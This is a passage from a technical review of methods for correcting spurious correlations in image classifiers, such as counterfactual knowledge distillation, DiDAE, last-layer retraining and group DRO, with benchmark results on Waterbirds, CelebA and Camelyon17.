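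Keeping the original object is the safest way to preserve the label, because the label stays correct even if the generated background looks wrong. If the object is replaced, the generator produces the core feature, so the result has to be checked. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) runs the same risk in a different way. Its method starts from images that the classifier got wrong, such as a dog on a bed classified as a cat, keeps the region that led to the error and regenerates the rest as a dog. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift and from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds.

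## The case for letting the classifier's own errors choose the images

Editing part of a photograph requires a mask around the core feature, and generating a new picture usually requires a description of the missing scenery. Other researchers try to avoid both by searching for the smallest realistic change to a photograph that makes the trained classifier switch its answer. They reason that whatever changed must affect the classifier's decision. If darker hair changes the answer from "blond" to "not blond", the classifier is using the right feature. If a heavier jaw changes it, the classifier relies on gender, and the altered picture is an example of the kind it gets wrong. The search can reveal this even if nobody suspected gender beforehand.

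Letting the classifier's errors choose the images is most attractive for spurious features that have no everyday name and no clear boundary, such as the stain on a tissue slide. A search that is allowed to alter every pixel can shift the colour of the whole slide if that is the quickest way to change the classifier's prediction.

The change has to be realistic because noise too faint to see, called an *adversarial perturbation*, can also flip a network's answer. A person can't learn from such noise what the network relies on. Programs called counterfactual explainers therefore run the search through a diffusion model. One of them, ACE, computes which pixel changes would raise the wrong label's score and passes them through the denoising process, which suppresses patterns that do not belong in a photograph. It then uses inpainting to keep the changed area small.

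### Turning a flipped answer into a training image

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a way to train on such images, with pictures of ovarian follicles as their use case. In 2025 Bender and colleagues extended the method and tested it on five datasets. "Distillation" here means passing a teacher's knowledge on to the classifier, and it works as follows:

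1. Train a classifier in the standard way.
2. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a different label, and generate an altered image $\tilde{x}$ to which the classifier gives that label.
3. Show both images to a teacher, who judges whether the real class has changed.
4. If it has not, add $\tilde{x}$ to the training set with the original label $y$.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat.

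(If the class really has changed, the 2025 paper's text adds the image under its new label, while its pseudocode leaves the image out. The group's later papers leave it out.)

Suppose the photograph shows a blond woman, and the training set contains hardly any blond men. The explainer has to produce a picture that the classifier labels "not blond", and it can do so in three ways. If it darkens her hair, the teacher agrees that the class has changed, and there is nothing to correct. If it makes the face masculine and leaves the hair alone, the teacher still labels the person blond, and the picture adds a blond man to the training set. If it changes both, the result is a dark-haired man, who belongs to a common group, and the picture does not reveal whether the hair or the face changed the classifier's prediction. An explainer that changes more than it must will often produce this third kind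 of picture, so the edits need to be small as well as realistic.

The new picture of a blond man has a large effect on training because the classifier misclassified it as "not blond", giving the correct label a probability below 50%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct label's logit therefore has a magnitude above 0.5, more than 50 times that for a photograph whose correct label already has a probability of 99%.

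Validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because the validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues use "feedback accuracy", the share of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class changed. If the explainer flips 200 answers and the teacher accepts 30, feedback accuracy is 15%. A rise to 75% after retraining would mean that the classifier's answer now mostly changes when the class does. In their CelebA examples, the early edits added or removed makeup, which often accompanies blond hair in that dataset, and the edits after retraining changed the hair colour.

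### Results with 1,000 images

The main comparison covers five tasks. The first, *Square*, is a toy dataset of small squares on plain backgrounds. The label depends on the square's brightness, and the spurious feature is the background's brightness. The second task is to recognise smiling faces in CelebA pictures. The researchers pasted a copyright tag into the corner of each picture and varied its opacity with the label. The third is the usual CelebA task of classifying hair as blond or not, with gender as the spurious feature. The fourth is tumour detection in Camelyon17, where the spurious feature is the hospital.

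The fifth dataset comes from toxicity tests in which someone has to count growing and dormant follicles in rat ovaries. Growing follicles have an extra layer of cells around the egg, but they also tend to be bigger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small dormant follicles, 459 big growing ones, 155 big dormant ones and 117 small growing ones, so a rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time.

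For the first four tasks, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and set the correlation between label and spurious feature to 0.96. If both are evenly split, they agree in 98% of the images, leaving about 20 that contradict the shortcut. The researchers report *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 50%. This measure is more lenient than worst-group accuracy because high accuracy on three groups can offset low accuracy on the fourth (90%, 90%, 90% and 46% average 79%), so these figures are not comparable with the worst-group results for the other methods.

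| Task | Standard training | Undirected diffusion edits | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
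| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use annotated examples to find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The undirected edits are made with the same diffusion model as the explainer but without using the classifier. They had no effect on three of the five tasks, which supports the idea that the classifier's errors should guide the generation.

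Counterfactual knowledge distillation scores highest on four tasks, though on the blond-hair task it beats last-layer retraining by only 1.6 points. That task's test set has 1,000 images, so each of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the researchers do not report variation between runs.

On Camelyon17, the method scores 78.7%, below RR-ClArC's 81.3%. Its main advantage matters least there, because the hospital is already a suspected source of spurious correlation and the dataset records which hospital each slide came from. RR-ClArC can use that record directly. For the follicles, by contrast, the researchers discovered the role of size only during preliminary analysis.

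Bender and colleagues argue that their method competed at a disadvantage, because every rival that uses group labels received perfect ones. But their method also had an advantage in most of the experiments, where its teacher was an *oracle*, a second classifier trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a classifier could simply use it. The oracle stands in for a human expert, whose patience would limit the number of images. The researchers tried a human teacher only on Square, with a milder correlation of 0.6, and found that the person's answers improved the classifier while random answers ruined it. Judging 1,000 altered pictures is also about as much work as recording the spurious feature in 1,000 photographs, although the expert doesn't have to know which feature to record.

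That matters most if the minority groups are empty. At a correlation of 1.0 on Square and on the smiling task, last-layer retraining and RR-ClArC could not run, because there were no counterexamples to reweight or learn from. Counterfactual knowledge distillation still worked. With a perfect correlation, nothing in the training set indicates whether the square or the background defines the label. The explainer generates pictures in which one changes without the other, and the teacher supplies the missing information about which one defines the label.

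The method also helped when the correlation was zero. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher was correcting other, unidentified spurious features. With only 1,000 images, the classifier may instead have benefited from any additional images with reliable labels. In either case, part of the improvement is unrelated to the feature under study.

### How much depends on the explainer

For these results the researchers used SCE, an explainer from their own group that builds on ACE. When they substituted three other diffusion-based explainers and kept the rest of the procedure, average group accuracy was as follows:

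| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE and DiME gave no gain on Square. On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME left the classifier below the 55.3% it reached with standard training, and only SCE helped. Bender and colleagues blame searches that fail to converge, too little variety, and a tendency to alter features that cover few pixels. The last explanation fits ACE's results, since ACE matched SCE on the smiling task, where the spurious feature is a small tag in the corner, and failed on the two tasks where the spurious feature fills most of the picture.

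The smallest change an explainer finds is not always the smallest possible. If an explainer cannot change the stain, its images will not show that the classifier uses the stain, and a teacher who sees only those images may conclude that nothing is wrong with the classifier.

### Why faces gain less than squares

The tasks start from different accuracies, which makes the raw gains hard to compare. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, divide the gain by the distance to a perfect score:

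$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{100\% - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is average group accuracy. For Square, the 2025 figures give $(94.5 - 51.1)/(100 - 51.1)$, or 89%. For blond hair they give $(79.1 - 72.7)/(100 - 72.7)$, or 23%. The other three tasks fall in between, with 58% for smiling, 52% for Camelyon17 and 53% for the follicles.

One reason for the difference is how much each classifier relied on the shortcut at the start. At 51.1%, the Square classifier used almost nothing but the background, so nearly all of its errors came from the shortcut, and the quickest way to flip its answer was to change the background. The hair classifier, at 72.7%, already used the hair to some extent. Some of its errors come from hair that is hard to judge or from training on only 1,000 pictures. Correcting the shortcut would not remove those errors, so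 100% is a realistic ceiling only for squares. Flipping the hair classifier's answer also exposes the shortcut less often, since darkening the hair may work just as well. The 2025 paper reports only that edits of blond women "occasionally" produce blond men.

Square images are also simpler than face photos. Two brightness values and the square's two coordinates determine everything in a Square image. The two features occupy separate pixels, which suits SCE because it limits its edits by masking regions. In face photos, gender affects the whole face and often the hair, and it comes with makeup and other attributes that also correlate with blond hair. A classifier that stops relying on one of these attributes may still rely on the others.

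Gains were also smaller when Bender and colleagues repeated the experiment on Camelyon17 with UNI, a large pretrained pathology model. A linear classifier on UNI's frozen features rose from 70.6% to 75.2%, and a fine-tuned version rose from 67.9% to 70.6%, closing 16% and 8% of the gap to 100%. The small network they had trained from scratch started lower, at 55.3%, but ended higher than both.

### Editing a frozen model's embedding

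SCE is slow because it adjusts each image many times, and each adjustment runs gradients back through the diffusion model. On a high-end graphics card it makes about one picture every 50 seconds, so 1,000 pictures take about 14 hours. Bender and Morik replaced these repeated adjustments with a single calculation. Their system, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), makes about 64 Square pictures or 12 faces per second, so 1,000 faces take less than a minute and a half.

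DiDAE begins with a frozen pretrained model, such as CLIP, that converts a picture into a list of numbers $z$, its *embedding*. It then divides the space of embeddings into a set of directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$. Ideally, moving along each direction changes one attribute, such as hair colour, and nothing else. If attribute labels are available, DiDAE rotates the directions to line up with the labelled attributes. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

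It then approximates the classifier by a weighted sum $w^\top z$, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. (Leave out the constant term for simplicity.) To flip the answer by changing attribute $k$ alone, it moves the embedding to

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\, v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ gives $w^\top z' = -w^\top z$, so the score keeps its size and changes its sign. Suppose a photograph of a blond woman scores 3, and $w^\top v_k$ is 1.5 for a direction that makes hair blonder and 0.5 for one that makes a face more feminine. Moving 4 units against the first direction should produce a picture of her with dark hair, and moving 12 units against the second should produce a picture of a blond man. SCE has trouble producing more than two different edits of a photograph, but DiDAE can make one for every direction.

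A diffusion model trained to reconstruct images from their embeddings turns $z'$ into an image. It starts from noise that would reproduce the original photograph, which preserves the pose and much of the detail that the embedding leaves out.

The separate directions also reduce the teacher's work. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 200 pictures per direction, judging every picture takes 10,000 decisions. If each direction always has the same meaning, the teacher can judge one collage per direction, which takes 10 decisions.

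On the blond-hair task, DiDAE closed 20.4% of the gap for a network trained from scratch, slightly less than SCE's 23.4%. (The DiDAE paper's table lists a starting accuracy of 74.3%, but the 20.4% is consistent with the 72.7% in the 2025 paper.) Unlike SCE, DiDAE also works for classifiers built directly on a pretrained model. A linear classifier on CLIP's features had an average group accuracy of only 55.0%, close to what it would get from gender alone. DiDAE raised this to 72.3%, closing 38% of the gap, while deleting the gender direction from the embedding raised it to 66.8%. Bender and Morik think deletion helps less because CLIP encodes gender redundantly along many directions, and that altering a picture changes all of them together.

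### The follow-up of October 2026

The formula for $z'$ gives an enormous step when the classifier hardly uses an attribute, because $w^\top v_k$ is then close to zero. With a value of 0.01, the blond woman's embedding would have to move 600 units, far beyond the embedding of any real face. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves each attribute only as far as its lowest or highest value in a validation set. It also uses a more exact method for recovering the original photograph.

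They repeated the less compute-intensive experiments with four random seeds. DiDAE now closed 35.5% of the gap on blond hair, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while a single run of SCE closed 23.4%. On Square, DiDAE closed 77.0% and SCE closed 90.6%. On Camelyon17, DiDAE closed 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one run of SCE closed 22.2%.

That last figure is less than half of the 52% that the 2025 results imply for the same explainer on the same dataset. The follow-up used a harder version, in which the hospital predicts the label in every training image, and retrained the classifier only once. But on Square, DiME closed 69.1% of the gap and ACE 38.8% (with an equally large standard deviation), although both had closed none of it in the earlier papers. The ranking of the explainers evidently depends heavily on the details of the run, so the 2025 comparison is weak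 evidence that ACE and DiME don't work.

For a linear classifier on CLIP's features, the share closed on blond hair rose from 38% to 70.6% in a single run. This classifier has an advantage because it uses the same embedding that DiDAE edits, and the researchers treat their results on separate networks as the more realistic test. Having the teacher judge whole directions instead of single pictures takes less work, but on faces it lowered the share closed from 32.7% to 20.9% for a network trained from scratch, because the directions do not separate the attributes cleanly.

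The follow-up's face experiments also use directions fitted to CelebA's annotated attributes, one of which is gender. Gender was therefore already a listed candidate, even if nobody had identified it as the spurious cue. The follow-up's ranking procedure is a better test of discovery because it starts from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's embedding, learned without labels. It first picks the few directions that best predict the classifier's output. It then edits photographs along each one, keeps the edits that should flip the answer, decodes them into pictures, and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts only if the classifier's answer changes and the new picture's embedding has moved in the intended direction.

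Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats in which they had planted a shortcut, the jet of water that a fireboat sprays. The water jet ranked first, with 444 predicted flips, of which 92 passed the checks. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, of which only 4 passed. Retraining on the edits judged spurious raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Nearly all of the improvement was on pictures without a water jet, where the shortcut causes the errors.

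In a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to tell freight cars from passenger cars, the ranking revealed two shortcuts, graffiti and rail tracks. Earlier researchers had already reported graffiti, but nobody had reported tracks. The repair is less impressive than the discovery, since average group accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.2%. The pictures with tracks included just 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, so 0.8 points amounts to about one photograph. The track edits often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails. The first author acted as the teacher for both ImageNet tests.

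### Small perturbations with the wrong label

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, also alter photographs until a classifier changes its answer. But they use no diffusion model, and they label each altered picture with the classifier's new, wrong answer. If the classifier now calls a waterbird a landbird, they label the picture "landbird", although any person would still see a waterbird. Counterfactual knowledge distillation would keep the label "waterbird".

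For a picture $x$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$, they look for the altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x', \tilde{y}) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_0$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is the classifier's loss on the target label, so lowering it flips the classifier's answer to that label. The third, $\hat{q}$, estimates how typical the picture is of the target class, which is why the researchers call the result "plausible". The last counts how many values have changed. The constants $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The resulting changes are so faint that they are magnified 40 times in the paper to make them visible.

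It seems strange that such training should work at all. Sadiku and colleagues build on an earlier finding about adversarial perturbations, which is that the faint pattern that fools a classifier contains real information about the target class. If the target labels are random, the visible bird and background no longer predict the label in the altered training set. Only the faint pattern does, so a new network learns from that, and what it learns carries over to ordinary photographs. (The paper's formal definition requires a wrong target label, while its description of the experiment has the label drawn at random. With two classes these are different procedures, because a random draw would leave half of the labels correct.)

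On Waterbirds, a network trained on the plausible perturbations reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.1% on ordinary test photographs, compared with 65.0% for standard training, a gain of 11.1 points that the paper rounds up to 12%. Networks trained on three kinds of perturbation made without the plausibility term did worse than standard training, at 56.6% to 63.0%. Average accuracy was about a point lower than with standard training.

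The gain does not seem to come from memorising the rare pictures. The network given standard training scored 99.9% on its worst group in the original training photographs but only 65.0% in the test set, a drop of about 35 points. The network trained on plausible perturbations scored 78.0% and 76.1%, a drop of about 2 points.

Sadiku and colleagues propose that the plausibility term steers the perturbations toward meaningful features of the target class, such as the shape of a bird. They support this with maps showing that the pixels that most influence each network shift from the background to the animal. But a typical training picture of a waterbird has water in it, and nothing in the formula favors the bird's features over the water. The term that counts changed values might matter more, since it discourages edits that spread across a large background. The closest comparison, a perturbation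 that reached 63.0%, omits both terms, so the experiment does not show which one was responsible.

The second dataset is SpuCoAnimals, which *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) introduced as a harder test than earlier benchmarks. Sadiku and colleagues used it to separate big dogs, mostly photographed outdoors, from small dogs, mostly photographed indoors. Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with standard training and 56.1% to 57.5% with perturbations made without the plausibility term. The researchers report that plausible perturbations are less affected by the spurious correlation than the other perturbations, but they claim an improvement over standard training only for Waterbirds. On SpuCoAnimals, average accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.8%.

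"Removes" is therefore too strong for the title. The gain over standard training comes from one benchmark, where the network still misclassifies almost a quarter of its worst group. The gain also depends on a low baseline. Ghosh's team and Yazdan Parast's team both measured worst-group accuracy above 74% for standard training on Waterbirds, less than two points below the result of Sadiku and colleagues' method.

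## The case for changing the training objective instead of the data

A network that labels a gull in a forest "landbird" may have features that respond correctly to the gull but give more weight to those that respond to the forest. If so, it already has the features it needs, and generating more gull images is an indirect way to correct their weights. Researchers who take this view leave the images unchanged. Some retrain the last layer, which combines the features into an answer. Others change the training objective so that rare groups count for more.

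### Bird features that survive standard training

The main evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on the usual kind of test picture and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was:

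| Training pictures | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassifies most images in its worst group. But when the background is removed, it classifies birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

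The same researchers found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a gull contributes 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes 3 points towards "landbird". The total favours "landbird" by 1 point, so the network is wrong. On a grey background, the gull's 2 points would lead the network to answer "waterbird". Halving the weight on the forest would also correct the error, since the total would then favour "waterbird" by half a point.

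One objection is that these networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so the bird features may owe little to training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second test without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the easy, spurious feature. The bottom half showed a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied on the digit and scored 0% on its worst group. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features to test whether they still contained the harder distinction. The classifier could tell a 7 from a 9 and a coat from a dress, but was much less accurate at telling a car from a truck. When 1% of the training images were exceptions to the correlation, all three distinctions could be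 recovered with high accuracy. The claim that core features survive therefore fails when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

The last row of the table shows that a low score does not prove a network has learned the spurious correlation. A network trained only on grey backgrounds cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds, but it scores 75.2% on the usual pictures, hardly better than the network with standard training. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse a classifier too.

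### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer retraining changes only those weights. First, the researchers train the whole network in the standard way, without any group labels. They then discard the last layer, compute the features $h(x_i)$ of each picture in a small group-balanced set of $m$ pictures, and fit new weights $w$:

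$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w^\top h(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

$\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Penalising it pushes many weights to exactly zero, which matters because there are more features than pictures. In the balanced set, water and land occur equally often with each kind of bird, so a feature that responds only to water does not lower the loss, and its weight tends to go to zero. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune.

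The balanced set usually comes from the validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number of images from each of the others. For Waterbirds, this gives four groups of 133, or 532 images. They repeat this with ten random draws and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points on each dataset. Some loss is expected because the background helps predict the label wherever the correlation still holds.

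These figures reflect new data as well as reweighting, because the validation set contains 133 new images of waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Jo and colleagues list 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA for a version that balances training images instead. The new images may therefore account for about 3 points on Waterbirds and almost 8 on CelebA, although the figures come from different papers.

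Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why refitting had sometimes helped even when the held-out set seemed as skewed as the training set. They found that group balance explained the gains. They had first suspected *neural collapse*, a late stage of training in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. Fresh images might correct that point if the majority groups dominated it, but the collapse did not occur within the usual length of training. With a held-out set exactly as imbalanced as the training set, refitting gave no improvement over standard training. When they matched the amount of data and its balance, the worst-group accuracies of refitted networks and networks given standard training were closely correlated, at above 0.9 on Waterbirds. Good features are thus necessary but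 not sufficient, because the correction comes from the balanced data, which can be applied by refitting the last layer with little computation.

Freezing the features also limits how far the network can change. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classifies these by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on ImageNet pictures stripped of their natural texture raised this to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs more than refitting the last layer did.

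The main difficulty is building the balanced set, since someone has to label its groups and the rarest group limits the size of all the others. If only five pictures of waterbirds on land were available, the balanced set would have 20 pictures for fitting 2,048 weights. More spurious features make the shortage worse because each one with two values doubles the number of groups, so two labels and three such features give 16. A set balanced only for background doesn't correct for other spurious features, such as picture quality. CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not, has eight spurious features (mentions of religions, genders and so on) and 16 overlapping groups. Jo and colleagues found that refitting on balanced training data scored 58.0% on it, no better than standard training at 58.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues used validation data instead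 and raised the score from 55.6% to 70.1%, so fresh examples can partly overcome the difficulty.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for large neural networks along with Waterbirds, changes the objective for the entire network, from the average loss to the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sums up the method as repeatedly finding the group with the highest loss and training only on that group. The actual algorithm is gentler, because switching abruptly from group to group makes training unstable. It gives every group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss:

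$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

It then adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights react. (Formally, the algorithm draws one group at a time and updates that group's weight. The formula above updates all groups together.)

For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5. Landbirds on land have a loss of 0.2, waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5, a large value chosen to make the change easy to see. The update multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ and the second by $e^{1} = 2.718$, giving 0.553 and 1.359. Dividing by their sum, 1.912, gives new weights of 0.29 and 0.71, so the next adjustment to the network depends more than twice as much on the waterbirds. If the losses stayed the same, the waterbirds' weight would rise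 to 0.86 after a second update and 0.94 after a third. In practice, their loss falls as the network trains more heavily on them, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

This adaptive weighting differs from giving each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size, which ignores that some groups are harder than others. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way, fixed weights scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while group DRO scored 91.4% and 88.9%. Standard training scored 63.7% and 47.8%, so simple reweighting achieved most of the gain.

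Group DRO did not work at first. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups, so how the groups are weighted no longer matters. When trained to that point, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, and standard training had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training image. One way is to penalize the sum of the squared weights, and Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty 10,000 times stronger than usual for Waterbirds. A network restricted this way must misclassify some training images, and the objective determines which ones. With standard training, the errors were concentrated in the rare groups, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. With group DRO, it was 84.6%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy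 of 6.7% for standard training and 86.0% for group DRO.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added a term of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then gives more weight to the small group, to allow for the accuracy it will lose on new images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

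### Finding the groups without labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace those labels with the mistakes of a first network. They train it briefly in the standard way and collect the training images it gets wrong into an error set $E$. They then train a second network from the start, counting each of those images $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

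$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

Training of the first network has to stop early, while it still misclassifies the exceptions. If training continues, the network memorises them and the error set ends up empty. In the early-stopping experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the network classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, so nearly all of that group would have entered the error set.

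On average across two image and two text tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It still needs group labels for the validation set, which Liu and colleagues found essential for tuning the length of the first run and the value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ to each dataset.

Networks also make mistakes for reasons other than a broken correlation. A mislabelled photograph has a high loss even when the network classifies birds well, so methods based on high losses give it extra weight. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. Automatic feature reweighting, which refits the last layer with extra weight on images that the first network classifies poorly, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

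Concept DRO finds the groups with the help of generated images but never trains the final classifier on them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, asked Stable Diffusion for 25 pictures each of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake. They passed these 100 pictures through a network that had received standard training on Waterbirds and fitted a linear classifier to its features, to tell land from water. The classifier's coefficients form a direction $v$ in feature space that points from water towards land. For every real photograph $x$ with features $f(x)$, they then computed the cosine similarity

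$$s(x) = \frac{v^\top f(x)}{\|v\|\,\|f(x)\|}$$

A photograph with a forest in it should score high, and one with a lake should score low. The researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assigned each photograph to one of them to infer its background. Combining the inferred background with the known bird label gives the four groups that group DRO needs. The inferred labels also replace validation group labels in deciding when to stop training.

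The method benefits from the first network's reliance on backgrounds, because a network that relies on them will represent them clearly. It also makes generation artefacts largely harmless. The land and water pictures come from the same generator, so the artefacts don't help to distinguish them, and the final classifier receives only photographs.

Concept DRO scored 5 points higher than *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds and 6.5 points higher on CelebA. The best rivals came much closer. One that does use validation group labels was 0.3 points behind Concept DRO on Waterbirds and 0.8 points ahead on CelebA. Concept DRO also benefited from well-chosen prompts, because Yang, Liu and colleagues knew that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo and broadleaf forests and wrote their prompts to match. The method requires that someone already suspects the background and that each minority group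 has at least a few real members, since group DRO cannot raise the weight of an empty group.

### Penalising relevance outside the object

Another change to the objective specifies which parts of the image the classifier should rely on. Earlier methods of this kind used masks of the whole object, while *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses masks of its parts, obtained without human annotation. GPT-4o-mini lists features that define a class, such as a long beak and wings for a bird. GroundedSAM, a model that finds and outlines whatever a text prompt describes, then searches 30 images per class for each feature, and the researchers drop features that it finds in fewer than 15% of them. This left 1,852 features for 500 ImageNet classes. All the features outlined in each fine-tuning image together form a mask $S$.

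A *relevance map* estimates how much each patch of the picture contributed to the network's answer. It starts from the score for the chosen class and distributes that score backwards through the layers. Let $r_p$, between 0 and 1, be the relevance of position $p$, and $N$ the number of positions in the picture. Two loss terms move relevance onto the named parts and off everything else:

$$L_{\text{parts}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{p \in S} \log \frac{1}{r_p} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{rest}} = \frac{1}{N - |S|} \sum_{p \notin S} \log \frac{1}{1 - r_p}$$

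A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the second sum, and one with a relevance of 0.1 adds only 0.11. A third term, $L_{\text{class}}$, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class it already predicts. Without it, the maps come to resemble the masks but accuracy drops. With the researchers' settings, the total is

$$L = 0.40\,L_{\text{parts}} + 0.96\,L_{\text{rest}} + 0.20\,L_{\text{class}}$$

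Fine-tuning takes 1,500 photographs, three for each of the 500 classes. The five benchmarks are ImageNet-A (photographs that standard classifiers get wrong), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings), ImageNet-R (art and cartoons), ImageNet-Sketch, and SI-Score, which moves, rotates and resizes objects. None of them divides its images into groups, so the scores are plain accuracy. The researchers report two sets of results for a mid-sized vision transformer, the second from a comparison with whole-object masks:

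| Benchmark | Main results: before | Main results: after | Mask comparison: before | Whole-object masks | Part masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.3% | 27.8% | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 54.3% | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 30.3% | 48.5% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| SI-Score, location | 34.3% | 39.2% | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
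| SI-Score, rotation | 40.3% | 52.2% | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
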